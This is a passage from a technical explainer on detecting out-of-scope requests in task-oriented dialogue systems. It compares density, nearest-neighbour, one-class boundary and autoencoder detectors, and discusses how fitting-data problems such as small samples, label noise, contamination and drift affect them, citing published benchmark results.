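This is also a true density. The only setting is the bandwidth h, the width of each small Gaussian, which has to be the same for both clusters. In the example, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives a density of 0.00003 at 0 and 0.09 at 6, so the detector easily rejects the middle. With a bandwidth of 4, the small Gaussians overlap so much that the density at 0 is higher than at the centre of either cluster. A bandwidth of 0.05 suits the card requests but gives practically zero density at 4.5, between two ordinary transfer requests.

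Kernel density estimation gets worse in high dimensions, according to scikit-learn's *Density Estimation*. If an embedding has 768 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two random requests averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 78. At a bandwidth of 1, a training request whose squared distance is 78 below average contributes about 10¹⁷ times as much as an average one, so a few neighbours determine the whole estimate. At a bandwidth of 10, it contributes only 1.5 times as much, so nearly all training requests count about equally. The score then depends mainly on distance from the overall mean, which is the same problem a single Gaussian has.

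### Distance to the nearest neighbours

If the closest neighbours determine the estimate, a detector can use their distance directly. The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance r_k from a new request to its k-th closest training request. With k = 2, the request at 0 has a score of 3, because its second-closest neighbour is 3 units away. No supported request is more than 2 units from its second-closest neighbour, so a threshold of 2.5 accepts all ten and rejects the request at 0.

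The distance corresponds to a density estimate. A ball of radius r_k around the new request contains k of the N training requests, so dividing their share by the ball's volume gives

p(v) ≈ k / (N c r_k^D)

where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A larger distance always means a lower estimate, so both rank requests the same way. But the estimate isn't a true density, because its total over all of space is infinite.

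*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) compared this score with the Mahalanobis distance on images. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance missed 37.9% of unfamiliar ones and the neighbour score missed 29.2%. On the photographs of house numbers, however, the Mahalanobis distance did better, missing 9.2% compared with 28.0% for the neighbour score.

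Scaling every vector to the same length was essential. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, skipping this step raised the miss rate by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tended to have longer vectors, which could put them far apart even when the vectors pointed in similar directions.

The choice of k also matters. Each cluster in the example has five requests, so with k = 6, the sixth neighbour of a card request is in the transfer cluster. A new request at −4 then scores 6 and one at 0 scores only 4, which reverses the correct ranking. CLINC150 has 100 training sentences per intent, so a k well above 100 could cause the same problem.

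Searching for nearest neighbours need not add much run time. Comparing a request with 15,000 embeddings of 768 numbers takes about 12 million multiplications, while the base version of RoBERTa needs roughly 85 million for each token. When Sun and colleagues searched all the ImageNet training images, the time per image rose from about 7 to 10 milliseconds. Searching a random 1% of them removed the extra time and raised the miss rate only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

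Sun and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a threshold on this distance makes the same decisions as an estimated optimal classifier. One assumption is that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly wherever familiar data is rare. Near misses don't fit this assumption well because they gather around supported requests. Uppaal and colleagues nevertheless found that, with an encoder that hadn't been fine-tuned, the score was much better than the Mahalanobis distance at detecting unseen news topics.

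### Local outlier factor

A single distance threshold does not adjust for how tightly each cluster is packed. A request at −3 is 0.9 from its second-nearest neighbour, so the threshold of 2.5 accepts it. But it is 0.8 from the nearest card request, which is twice the width of the card cluster.

The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around a request with the density around its neighbours. Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, applied it to dialogue. The calculation starts with a reachability distance between request A and neighbour B:

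reach(A, B) = max(distance from B to its own k-th neighbour, distance from A to B)

The local density of A, written lrd(A), is one divided by the average reachability distance to its k neighbours. The score is

LOF(A) = average lrd of A's neighbours / lrd(A)

A value near 1 means that the area around A is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours. With k = 2, the request at −3 scores 5.7, while one at 6.8, just as far beyond the edge of the transfer cluster, scores only 1.3. The request at 0, in the empty middle, scores 1.7 and no supported request exceeds 1.25, so a threshold of 1.5 rejects both 0 and −3. However, the score at 0 isn't far above the threshold, because the nearest neighbours there belong to the loose cluster. An unsupported request near an intent with varied wording can therefore look normal. The score only ranks requests, and it can be high even where the absolute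 density is fairly high.

Lin and Xu used the local outlier factor with an LSTM encoder and withheld some intents as unknown. They also changed the encoder's training objective to widen the margin between intents, which made each cluster more compact. With half of SNIPS's intents known, F1 on unknown intents was 69.4% with ordinary training and 84.1% with the new objective. The method did much worse on ATIS, a set of airline requests whose intents all concern flights. F1 fell from 69.6% with a quarter of the intents known to 39.6% with three quarters known. Lin and Xu attribute this to intents with overlapping meanings, such as asking for a flight and asking for a flight number.

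### One-class boundaries

If a detector only has to accept or reject, it can learn a boundary without estimating a density. The one-class support vector machine maps the training requests into another space and looks for a flat surface that separates them from the origin by the widest margin. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is

f(v) = Σ_n α_n exp(−‖v − v_n‖² / 2h²) − ρ

Training finds the weights α_n, which add up to one, and the offset ρ. The detector rejects a request if f(v) is negative. Many weights are usually zero. The training requests with positive weights are the support vectors, and at run time the detector compares a new request only with these.

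With a bandwidth of 0.5 in the example, the sum at 0 is below 0.0004 whatever the weights, while ρ is at least 0.1, so the detector rejects a request in the middle. The formula resembles kernel density estimation, and with equal weights the two methods rank requests identically. But the learned function isn't a density, because training sets the weights to draw a boundary.

A setting called ν limits the share of training requests that can fall outside the boundary. An older version of scikit-learn's guide *Novelty and Outlier Detection* says there is no exact rule for choosing the kernel's bandwidth. The current version adds that one-class support vector machines are sensitive to outliers in the training data, which is a problem if a company's logs contain unsupported requests.

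Support vector data description (SVDD) fits the smallest sphere around the training requests, usually leaving a few outside. The score is the distance from the sphere's centre. Without a kernel, a sphere around all ten requests in the example would run from −4.2 to 6 and include the empty middle. With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD can draw separate regions and is equivalent to the one-class support vector machine. Deep SVDD instead trains a neural network to map familiar data into a small sphere. Developers have to prevent the network from mapping every input to the same point, which would minimise the sphere but make the detector useless.

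### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a vector into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training only on supported requests, it should reconstruct similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the squared error:

s(v) = ‖v − v̂‖²

where v̂ is the reconstruction. Computing it requires only one pass through a small network, and the cost doesn't grow with the number of training requests.

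Ryu and colleagues used this score for a Korean dialogue system with eight domains, including car navigation, restaurant information and the weather. They trained an LSTM to identify the domain of each supported sentence and used its internal representation as the sentence embedding. The autoencoder compressed this embedding to half its length. They trained both networks on 80% of 5,755 supported sentences and tested the detector on the remaining 20% and on 2,200 unsupported sentences about finance, jobs, small talk, stocks and studying.

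Ryu and colleagues reported error rates of 14.1% for a one-class support vector machine and 20.3% for a nearest-neighbour method, using the same embeddings that gave the 7.0% reported earlier. The nearest-neighbour method used Jaccard distance, which is designed for comparing sets, so its poor result is weak evidence about the Euclidean version. The 7.0% may also be somewhat too low, because they reported only the best of several training settings and described no separate validation set for choosing among them.

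The autoencoder's success depended on the embedding. When it received plain averages of word vectors instead, its error rate was 34.2%, the worst of the five methods Ryu and colleagues compared. As they increased the number of domains from two to seven, the average error rate rose, but it fell at eight. They concluded that more domains make reconstruction error less reliable but help the encoder learn better embeddings.

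Reconstruction error isn't a density, and it can be low where there is no data. Suppose the ten requests are points on a diagonal line, from (−4.2, −4.2) to (6, 6). An autoencoder can compress each point to its position on the line and reconstruct it perfectly. A linear autoencoder will also perfectly reconstruct (0, 0), in the empty middle, and (100, 100), far outside the data, so it will detect only points off the line.

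Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct points at any distance from the training data, and found similar failures in nonlinear ones. A small network trained on two clusters had low reconstruction error in an area between them. Another, trained on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, had an error of 0.014 on an artificial image that resembled none of them, while its lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The failures didn't appear in every run, so they are hard to rule out by testing.

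Networks whose units level off at extreme inputs were less likely to reconstruct distant points but could still fail on points between clusters. Ryu and colleagues' autoencoder used tanh units, which level off this way, so it is probably more likely to miss unfamiliar requests that fall between its domains than those far from all of them.

### Several clusters per intent

A method published in July 2026 returns to explicit clusters but gives each one its own boundary. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* uses K-means to divide each intent's training requests into two groups. K-means repeatedly assigns each request to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its requests. For every group, the method computes the distances d from the requests to their centre and sets a radius:

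r = mean(d) + λ · standard deviation(d)

The score is distance divided by radius, so a request on a boundary scores 1. This is why the threshold is always 1. If the distances in a group average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, λ = 0.5 gives a radius of 11. A request 12.1 from the centre scores 1.1, and the detector rejects it unless it falls within another group's boundary.

Although the threshold is fixed, λ still has to be chosen, and it determines how strict the detector is. The researchers set it to 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for the other datasets, using some unsupported requests in the validation data, so the method isn't strictly one-class. Both values set tight limits. If distances followed a bell curve, about 31% of a group's own requests would lie outside its radius at λ = 0.5 and 16% at λ = 1. In the ten-request example, with one centre per cluster and λ = 1, the middle scores 2.05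 and is outside, but so are the four requests at the ends of the clusters, which score 1.03.

The table compares F1 scores with the best score from seven earlier methods on each measure. Banking77 is a set of customer requests with 77 intents.

| Dataset, share of intents known | Unknown: new method | Unknown: best baseline | Known: new method | Known: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 25% | 95.0% | 93.6% | 71.8% | 79.6% |
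| CLINC150, 75% | 87.1% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 89.0% |
| Stackoverflow, 25% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% |
| Stackoverflow, 75% | 75.6% | 74.6% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Banking77, 25% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 73.1% |
| Banking77, 75% | 86.5% | 69.4% | 70.3% | 86.4% |

The method was the best at detecting unknown intents in every test, with its largest gains on Banking77, but it usually did worse on known intents. The researchers attribute this to the small language models that classify requests after the detector accepts them. The tight radii probably also contribute, since every supported request that the detector rejects lowers the score on known intents.

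The paper doesn't compare two centres per intent with one, so it is unclear how much the second centre helps. The encoder clearly matters. With a quarter of the intents known on Stackoverflow, replacing MiniLM with a larger generative language model lowered F1 on unknown intents from 94.5% to 45.0%.

### Comparing the methods on the same embeddings

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025), a broader comparison, also found that the embedding matters more than the detector. It tested detectors on 12 text datasets, including news, emails and film reviews, with 33 embeddings of each. Some classes were treated as normal and others as anomalies. The table gives average AUROC, first over all embeddings and then with the best embedding for each dataset.

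| Method | All embeddings | Best embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 78.88% | 89.45% |
| Local outlier factor | 78.28% | 88.23% |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 3) | 77.74% | 90.71% |
| One-class support vector machine | 74.69% | 89.66% |
| Kernel density estimation | 73.37% | 89.31% |
| Deep SVDD | 70.05% | 85.03% |

Xiao and Fan conclude that nearest neighbours performed best on average, but this holds only with the best embedding for each dataset, and choosing that embedding requires labelled anomalies. Averaged over all embeddings, the autoencoder and the local outlier factor did slightly better. Kernel density estimation did nearly as well as the leading methods when the embedding was good, so its trouble estimating densities in high dimensions doesn't necessarily ruin its ranking. With the best embeddings, it was within two points of the one-class support vector machine on every dataset,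 as their similar formulas would suggest.

None of the methods handled small differences in meaning well. With positive film reviews as normal data and negative ones as anomalies, nearest neighbours reached only 73.4% even with the best embedding, and the other methods in the table scored between 54% and 65%. The datasets don't include requests to a dialogue system, but telling supported requests from near misses is a similar problem.

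| Method | What developers fit | True density? | Work per request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | One mean and covariance | Yes | One distance | Accepts gaps between clusters |
| Gaussian mixture | Several weighted Gaussians | Yes | One distance per component | Too many parameters for small clusters |
| Kernel density | A bandwidth; keeps all requests | Yes | One distance per training request | One bandwidth for all clusters; high dimensions |
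| Nearest neighbour | Nothing; keeps requests and sets k | No | Search of stored requests | Ignores differences in cluster spread |
| Local outlier factor | Local densities of stored requests | No | Neighbour search | Lenient near loose clusters |
| One-class support vector machine | Weights and an offset | No | One kernel value per support vector | Sensitive to bandwidth and stray training data |
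| Enclosing sphere | A centre and radius, sometimes a network | No | One distance, after any network | A plain sphere includes gaps |
| Autoencoder | A compressing network | No | One network pass | Can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs |
| Multi-cluster boundary | Centres, variances and radii | No | One distance per centre | Tight radii reject supported requests |

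## The in-distribution data used for fitting

A one-class detector treats a request as familiar only if it resembles the requests that developers fitted it to, so flaws in that data lead to detection errors. The fitting set may be too small, have wrong intent labels, cover too few ways of phrasing a request, include requests the system doesn't support, or be out of date.

### Too few requests for the covariance

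The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix C. If N embeddings have D numbers each, C is singular, meaning it has no inverse, whenever N is at most D. The deviations from the mean add up to zero, so they span at most N − 1 dimensions. Some direction u is then at right angles to all of them, and the variance along it is

uᵀCu = (1/N) Σ_n (uᵀ(v_n − μ))² = 0

Computing the distance would require dividing by this zero. Subtracting a separate mean for each of K intents makes the problem slightly worse, because the deviations then span at most N − K dimensions.

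When the covariance matrix can't be inverted, a common workaround is to use its pseudoinverse, which ignores directions with no variance. If the only two fitting requests are at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), all the variation is along one diagonal. A new request at (1, −1) is off that diagonal, but the pseudoinverse gives it a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0 from the mean, less than the 1 it gives the fitting request at (1, 1). This is a serious flaw with a fine-tuned encoder, because Podolskiy and colleagues found that unsupported requests stand out most in the directions where supported ones hardly vary.

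Talur and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty with small datasets comes from estimating the covariance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on ROSTD with only five examples of each intent, 60 in all. They computed the covariance either from 60 requests or from the full training set of about 30,000, which a team with only 60 examples wouldn't have. The last row gives Podolskiy and colleagues' results with all the data.

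| Examples for training the encoder | Requests for the covariance | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of OOD | Misses when it accepts 95% of ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per intent | 60 | 84.98% | 37.95% | 75.42% |
| 5 per intent | 30,000 | 98.92% | 4.07% | 4.92% |
| All | 30,000 | 99.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Most of the loss came from an inaccurate covariance estimate, since an encoder trained on 60 requests was nearly as good as one trained on 30,000 once the covariance was accurate. AUROC rose sharply up to about 400 requests and modestly after that. A covariance matrix estimated from 400 requests is still singular in 768 dimensions, so detection can be good without an invertible matrix, as long as the data cover the directions relevant to detection.

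With slightly more requests than dimensions, the covariance matrix is invertible but inaccurate. If 768-dimensional embeddings were Gaussian and developers fitted one mean and covariance to 1,500 requests, the average squared distance of those requests from the mean would be 768. New supported requests would average about 1,580, because the sample underestimates the variance in some directions and inverting the matrix magnifies those errors. With 15,000 requests, the average for new ones would fall to about 810. A threshold based on the fitting data would therefore reject nearly all new supported requests with the smaller sample, and still too many with the larger one.

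Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, found that about 1,000 sentences were enough for a Gaussian to reach its best performance at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. However, they fitted it to individual tokens, which gave about 15,000 vectors at an average of 15 tokens per sentence. A detector that uses one vector per request would need about 15,000 requests to get as many.

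### Shrinkage and diagonal estimates

Adding an assumption about the covariance's shape can make it usable without more data. Talur and colleagues compared three ways to do this.

- The diagonal estimate keeps the variance of each number and sets all correlations to zero: C_diag = β diag(C), with β = 1 in their tests.
- The shrinkage estimate mixes C with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction: C_shrink = (1 − α) C + α (tr(C)/D) I. Here tr(C)/D is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α was 0.1.
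- The Ledoit–Wolf estimate uses the same formula but calculates α from the data, choosing the value that minimises the expected squared error against the true covariance.

In the two-request example, shrinkage with α = 0.1 changes the variances along the two diagonals from 2 and 0 to 1.9 and 0.1, the same as in the earlier correlated example. The request at (1, −1) therefore correctly gets a much larger distance than the one at (1, 1), while the diagonal estimate still gives both the same distance.

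The table gives AUROC with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 runs. The energy score uses log Σ_k exp(z_k), which, unlike softmax confidence, falls when all of a classifier's logits fall.

| Dataset | Fitting requests | Uncorrected | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.13% | 93.87% | 94.39% | 94.33% | 92.13% | 93.92% |
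| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 15 | 71.39% | 94.79% | 94.94% | 94.93% | 92.96% | 93.43% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.63% | 90.46% | 90.23% | 90.23% | 89.27% | 88.92% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.34% | 94.42% | 94.84% | 94.76% | 94.08% | 94.95% |

Shrinkage added 9 points on ROSTD and almost 14 on SNIPS, but only half a point on CLINC150, where the 150 intents provide nearly as many requests as the embeddings have dimensions. Without shrinkage, the Mahalanobis distance was worse than plain softmax on the first three datasets. With it, the distance was slightly better than softmax and energy there, but by less than the variation between runs. Shrinkage fixes a problem that softmax and energy don't have, so the case for the Mahalanobis distance is weaker with few examples than with the full data.

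With ten examples per intent on CLINC150, the uncorrected distance reached 96.07%, shrinkage 96.05% and the diagonal estimate 95.73%. That was enough data to estimate correlations, so the diagonal estimate, which ignores them, did slightly worse. In Li, Zhu and colleagues' grammar test, where data was plentiful, a diagonal covariance lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 75.5%. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is a sensible default because it adds less of the assumed shape as the data grow and has no setting to tune. *SABRE* (2026), a system for choosing between image detectors, uses an estimate of this type for every Mahalanobis score.

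### What happens when developers add intents

More intents provide more requests for fitting but also make detection harder. When Talur and colleagues trained on subsets of CLINC150's intents, with ten examples per intent, detection got worse as the number of intents grew. Going from 3 to 20 intents reduced the distance between an unsupported request and the nearest intent's centre by 20%. With all 150 intents, the average distance between supported and unsupported requests was 37% smaller.

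Detection can get worse as an assistant supports more kinds of request. Geometry explains this better than the growing number of supported requests in the test, because AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of supported to unsupported requests. In a fixed embedding, adding a centre can only reduce the distance from a request to its nearest centre or leave it unchanged. An assistant that handles only bank balances can easily reject a question about car insurance, but one that also handles home insurance has a centre much closer to that question. A team that adds functions therefore has to set the threshold again and shouldn't expect the old detection rate.

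### Wrong intent labels

Intent labels affect the detector through the fine-tuned encoder and, in the class-conditional form, through each intent's mean. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, studied wrong labels in image classification, using 20 detection methods and 396 classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 96.1% with clean labels. With human annotators' labels, of which 9%, 17% or 40% were wrong, its AUROC was 87.9%, 92.4% and 86.7%, respectively. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell more steadily, from 93.6% with clean labels to 90.1%, 87.7% and 86.3%.

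Label errors do not always hurt performance. On photographs of clothing, the Mahalanobis distance scored 91.0% with noisy labels, 38% of which were wrong, and 87.1% with clean labels. Still, even a modest share of errors can lower the score by several points, which is more than the gap between most of the density models compared earlier.

Most methods could hardly tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong, which caused much of the trouble. In a dialogue system, flagging a supported request that the classifier would have misread prevents the wrong action, but it still counts as a false alarm and the customer gets the fallback.

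*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) reports that methods for training accurate classifiers on noisy labels are largely ineffective when applied directly to OOD detection. These methods correct the predicted probabilities of known classes, but a detector needs features that separate known classes from everything else. A team with unreliable labels could instead use a single mean for all requests and train the encoder without labels, although both choices have the drawbacks described earlier.

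### Coverage of phrasing

Even a large, correctly labelled fitting set can omit the way many customers speak. If a team's staff wrote every example, the detector may flag "stick fifty quid in my saver" as unfamiliar, even though it will accept "transfer £50 to savings".

In grammar tests, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how the source of the fitting text affected accuracy. They fitted a Gaussian to 1,000 sentences from one genre at a time, then checked how often it gave the unacceptable sentence in a pair the more abnormal score. Accuracy was 84.0% with fiction, 82.8% with news, 79.7% with academic writing and 79.5% with speech. They suggest that fiction and news did better because their vocabulary and grammar were closer to those of the test sentences. Detecting unsupported intents is a different problem, but the accuracy of a detector fitted to written examples and used on transcribed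 calls probably also depends on the source of its fitting text.

A detector that uses a language model's lower layers could also flag an ordinary request because it contains a rare word, such as the name of a street or a new product. In the lower layers of all three language models tested, infrequent tokens were at the edge of the Gaussian and common ones were near its centre. The effect faded in higher layers.

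Real logs cover the variety of phrasing better than invented examples, but they represent intents unevenly. If 30% of customers ask for their balance and 0.1% report a death in the family, a density fitted to the raw logs will be much lower around the second intent. Reports of a death will then be wrongly flagged as unfamiliar more often than balance requests, even though a poor reply to them does more harm. Computing a mean for each intent and weighting all intents equally avoids this, but it requires intent labels.

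### Unsupported requests in the fitting data

Logs also contain unsupported requests, and a detector fitted to them learns that these are normal. Suppose a fraction ε of the fitting requests are unsupported and form a cluster at a distance Δ from the mean of the supported ones. If both groups have a variance of σ² along the line between them, the overall mean moves by εΔ and the variance along that line grows to σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ². A new request at the centre of the unsupported cluster then gets a squared distance along the line of

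(1 − ε)²Δ² / (σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²)

With σ = 1 and Δ = 10, the cluster's squared distance is 100 for clean data, 49 with 1% contamination and 16 with 5%. However far away the cluster is, its squared distance stays below (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 for 1% contamination and 19 for 5%. In 768 dimensions, the squared distances of supported requests have a standard deviation of about 39 under the Gaussian model. Contamination of 5% can therefore hide a whole group of unsupported requests that differ from supported ones in only one direction, an effect statisticians call masking.

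Clusters like this are likely in practice because many customers ask for the same unsupported function. Unrelated stray requests distort the covariance less, since each one mostly affects a different direction.

The estimators from the few-shot experiments don't solve this problem. All of them start from C, so anything that distorts C distorts them too. Talur and colleagues call them robust, but the estimators protect only against the effects of small samples.

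Contamination also shifts the threshold. If 30 of 1,000 calibration requests are unsupported and have the most abnormal scores, a threshold set to flag 5% of them will flag those 30 and only 20 of the 970 supported requests. The false alarm rate is then 2.1% instead of the intended 5%, and the detector misses more unsupported requests than it would with clean calibration data.

Tests on text confirm that contamination harms detection, though they don't use dialogue data. *SIM* (2026), a method for finding anomalous words, replaced up to 10% of the normal token embeddings with random noise with three times the data's standard deviation. All the detectors got worse as the share of noise grew, but at 10% its method still did better than its competitors did on clean data. These results may not carry over to real unsupported requests, which have sensible embeddings and tend to cluster, unlike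 random noise.

In *A Robust Autoencoder Ensemble-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Text*, Pantin and Marsala (2024) contaminated the data with real documents, so that 10% of it was anomalous. The anomalies came either from unrelated topics or from neighbouring ones under the same heading. On newsgroup posts, a one-class support vector machine had an AUROC of 88.4% with unrelated topics and 68.1% with neighbouring ones. On scientific abstracts the two scores were close, at 87.6% and 88.9%. The comparison doesn't include clean fitting data, so it can't separate the harm done by contamination from the difficulty of detecting the anomalies.

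### Cleaning the data or limiting its influence

*RoCA* (2025), a method for time series, groups the existing remedies into three kinds.

- Soft boundaries let a share of the training points fall outside the normal region, like the ν setting of a one-class support vector machine.
- Refinement trains a first model, drops the points it finds most suspicious and trains again.
- Latent outlier exposure keeps the suspicious points and uses them as examples of what to reject.

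Refining a Gaussian fit would mean discarding the most distant few percent of requests and recomputing the mean and covariance, but masking limits how well this works. In the example with 5% contamination, discarding the most distant 5% of requests in 768 dimensions would remove only about a tenth of the unsupported ones. A standard alternative, the minimum covariance determinant, searches for the subset of requests whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, but that subset must contain more requests than dimensions. Grouping the logs and having a person read a few requests from each group may be the more reliable way to find a missing function that many customers want.

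Pantin and Marsala's method reduces the influence of suspicious documents instead of removing them. It trains 20 autoencoders, each with different random connections missing, and takes the median of their scores. The training loss uses the reconstruction error without squaring it, so a very unusual document has less effect on training. When the contamination came from neighbouring topics, the method's AUROC was 71.8% on newsgroup posts and 88.0% on news stories, compared with 68.1% and 75.5% for the support vector machine.

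Nearest-neighbour detectors can reduce the effect of unsupported requests in the stored data by using more neighbours. If k, the number of neighbours, is 1, a single unsupported request makes every similar request look familiar. *COMET* (2026) averages the distance over several neighbours, so a few bad entries can't change the score much. It tested this on time series with anomalies in up to 25% of the training steps. The protection fails if the logs contain more than k copies of the same unsupported request.

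### Drift and refitting

Requests change after launch as customers learn what the assistant understands, new products get nicknames, or app updates change button labels. The embeddings of requests the system still supports then move away from the old fitting data.

Small changes add up over many dimensions. Under the Gaussian model with 768 independent dimensions, if the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation in every dimension, a threshold set for 5% false alarms would give about 7%. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation would give about 20%. Changes in spread can also raise false alarms. The usual scores on CLINC150 and ROSTD barely measure this risk, because the held-out requests come from the same collection effort as the fitting data.

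Refitting the density takes little compute if the encoder stays fixed. Developers embed the recent requests, recompute the averages and set a new threshold. If they also retrain the encoder, they have to embed all the old requests again, because the new encoder produces different vectors.

Choosing which recent requests to include is harder, because simply keeping those the detector accepted gradually narrows the range it accepts. For a one-dimensional bell curve with limits that accept the central 95%, refitting to the accepted requests alone reduces the estimated standard deviation by 13%. Limits calculated in the same way then reject 8.8% of supported requests, rising to about 11% after a second round. The detector is most likely to exclude new phrasing, which is what the fitting data most lacks. Any near misses it wrongly accepted also enter the fitting data and are then scored as more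 familiar.

Including all recent traffic avoids narrowing the data but brings in unsupported requests. *LoD* (2025) filters such mixed data by deliberately giving the unlabelled examples unreliable labels and training a network on them. Networks tend to learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later, so the loss falls at different rates for correctly and wrongly labelled examples. This difference is used to identify which examples are probably OOD. A simpler approach is to have people label a random sample of both accepted and flagged requests. The team can also use these labels to estimate how common unsupported requests are, which it needs to know to predict the detector's precision.

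### Generating requests to reject

Cleaner fitting data still doesn't show where supported requests end, so some teams create artificial unsupported requests, called pseudo-OOD data. Developers can't fit the density model to these requests, but they can use them to train the encoder or choose the threshold.

Zheng and colleagues generated sentences that look like supported requests but match no intent. An autoencoder learns to turn requests into vectors and back into words. A generator produces new vectors, and a second network trains it to make them resemble the real ones. An intent classifier also rewards the generator for vectors whose sentences it can't assign to any intent. The generated sentences include "Please obtain French" and "How can make my phone get". They then trained the assistant's classifier to be confident on real requests and to spread its probability evenly over all intents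 for generated ones.

The tests used softmax-based detection on CLINC150 and on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's assistant. The Bixby tests used either withheld intents, which resemble supported ones, or chitchat and nonsense from user logs as the unfamiliar requests. The table gives AUROC.

| Extra training data | CLINC150 | Bixby, withheld intents | Bixby, chitchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 72.7% | 88.4% |
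| Supported requests with random words replaced | 94.0% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| Generated requests | 95.4% | 73.8% | 98.5% |
| Generated requests, using unlabelled data | 95.8% | 75.9% | 98.6% |
| Raw unlabelled data, treated as OOD | 93.5% | 33.7% | 92.8% |

The researchers designed the generated requests to be near misses, but these helped most with chitchat, adding 10 points there and only about one on withheld intents. Replacing words at random gave most of the same benefit. Treating logs as negative examples (last row) made the detector much worse than guessing on the withheld intents, probably because training taught the classifier to be unsure about the supported requests in the logs.

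Rashwan and colleagues instead mix the vectors h_α and h_β of two requests from different intents:

h = θ h_β + (1 − θ) h_α

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. These points fill the gaps between intents but never lie beyond them. With θ drawn evenly, a tenth of the points are also within 5% of the way from one of the two real requests, so training marks some vectors as unsupported that are almost identical to supported ones. This may be one reason to add borrowed questions as well, and each pass through the data uses 500 of each kind.

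### Borrowed and machine-written examples

*GOLD* (Chen and Yu, 2021) starts from a small set of real unsupported requests, equal to 1% of the supported training data. For each request, it finds similar sentences in other collections, such as questions from Quora, and swaps them into the original dialogue. It keeps each result that at least two of three existing detectors classify as unsupported, then trains a classifier on the real and borrowed examples.

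On STAR, a set of task-oriented dialogues, training on similar borrowed sentences gave an AUROC of 86.8%, compared with 80.0% for the best detector without such training. Random borrowed sentences gave 85.3%, so choosing similar ones helped only slightly. A classifier trained on all the real unsupported examples reached 98.7%, so borrowed data was a limited substitute for them.

The real examples mattered more. Halving their number and doubling the borrowed sentences for each one lowered a second score on STAR from 38.9% to 19.8%. The paper labels this score AUROC, although the values fit AUPR. Medical questions, which are far from anything in the dialogues, gave 27.2%. Unlabelled sentences from the same dialogues, most of them supported, gave 21.9%. Useful negative examples therefore have to be close to the supported requests without being supported themselves, which is hard to arrange without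 knowing what customers will ask.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to generate examples of unfamiliar text, then trained a smaller Llama model to recognise such text. To get text close to the familiar data, they included familiar examples in the prompt. To get more distant text, they had the model write a few examples and then write more like them. The table gives the share of unfamiliar text that each detector missed while accepting 95% of familiar text.

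| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Softmax, no OOD training | Trained on generated OOD | Trained on real OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 92.3% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Online comments | Hate speech | 92.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chatbot answers, one type of harm | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
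| Chatbot answers, one type of harm | Discrimination and insults | 93.4% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Generated text worked as well as real data for maths problems but left more than half of the unfamiliar answers undetected when they differed only in the type of harm. On the sexual content, drugs and weapons test, it also lowered accuracy on the familiar task from 83.5% to 68.9%. Accuracy on familiar text varied with the unfamiliar set, which suggests the researchers trained a separate detector for each one. An assistant's developers don't know in advance which unfamiliar requests to generate.

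Training on outliers can also make a classifier less tolerant of harmless variation. In experiments on small photographs, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this training improved the detection of new kinds of object but hurt performance on familiar objects in a different style. Similarly, a bank's assistant might get better at refusing requests for poems but worse at understanding a balance enquiry in slang.

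## A full pipeline for requests beyond a booking system's functions

A hotel-booking assistant can search a database and reserve a room, but guests also ask whether the hotel has a gym or allows dogs. The answers are usually on a web page, which the booking functions can't access. In *Towards Zero and Few-shot Knowledge-seeking Turn Detection in Task-orientated Dialogue Systems*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2021) introduced REDE (representation learning and density estimation), which detects these questions so that the assistant can look up the answers. REDE combines an adapted encoder, a Gaussian and a tuned threshold. The paper reports its results in enough detail for readers to check some of its claims.

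### The task

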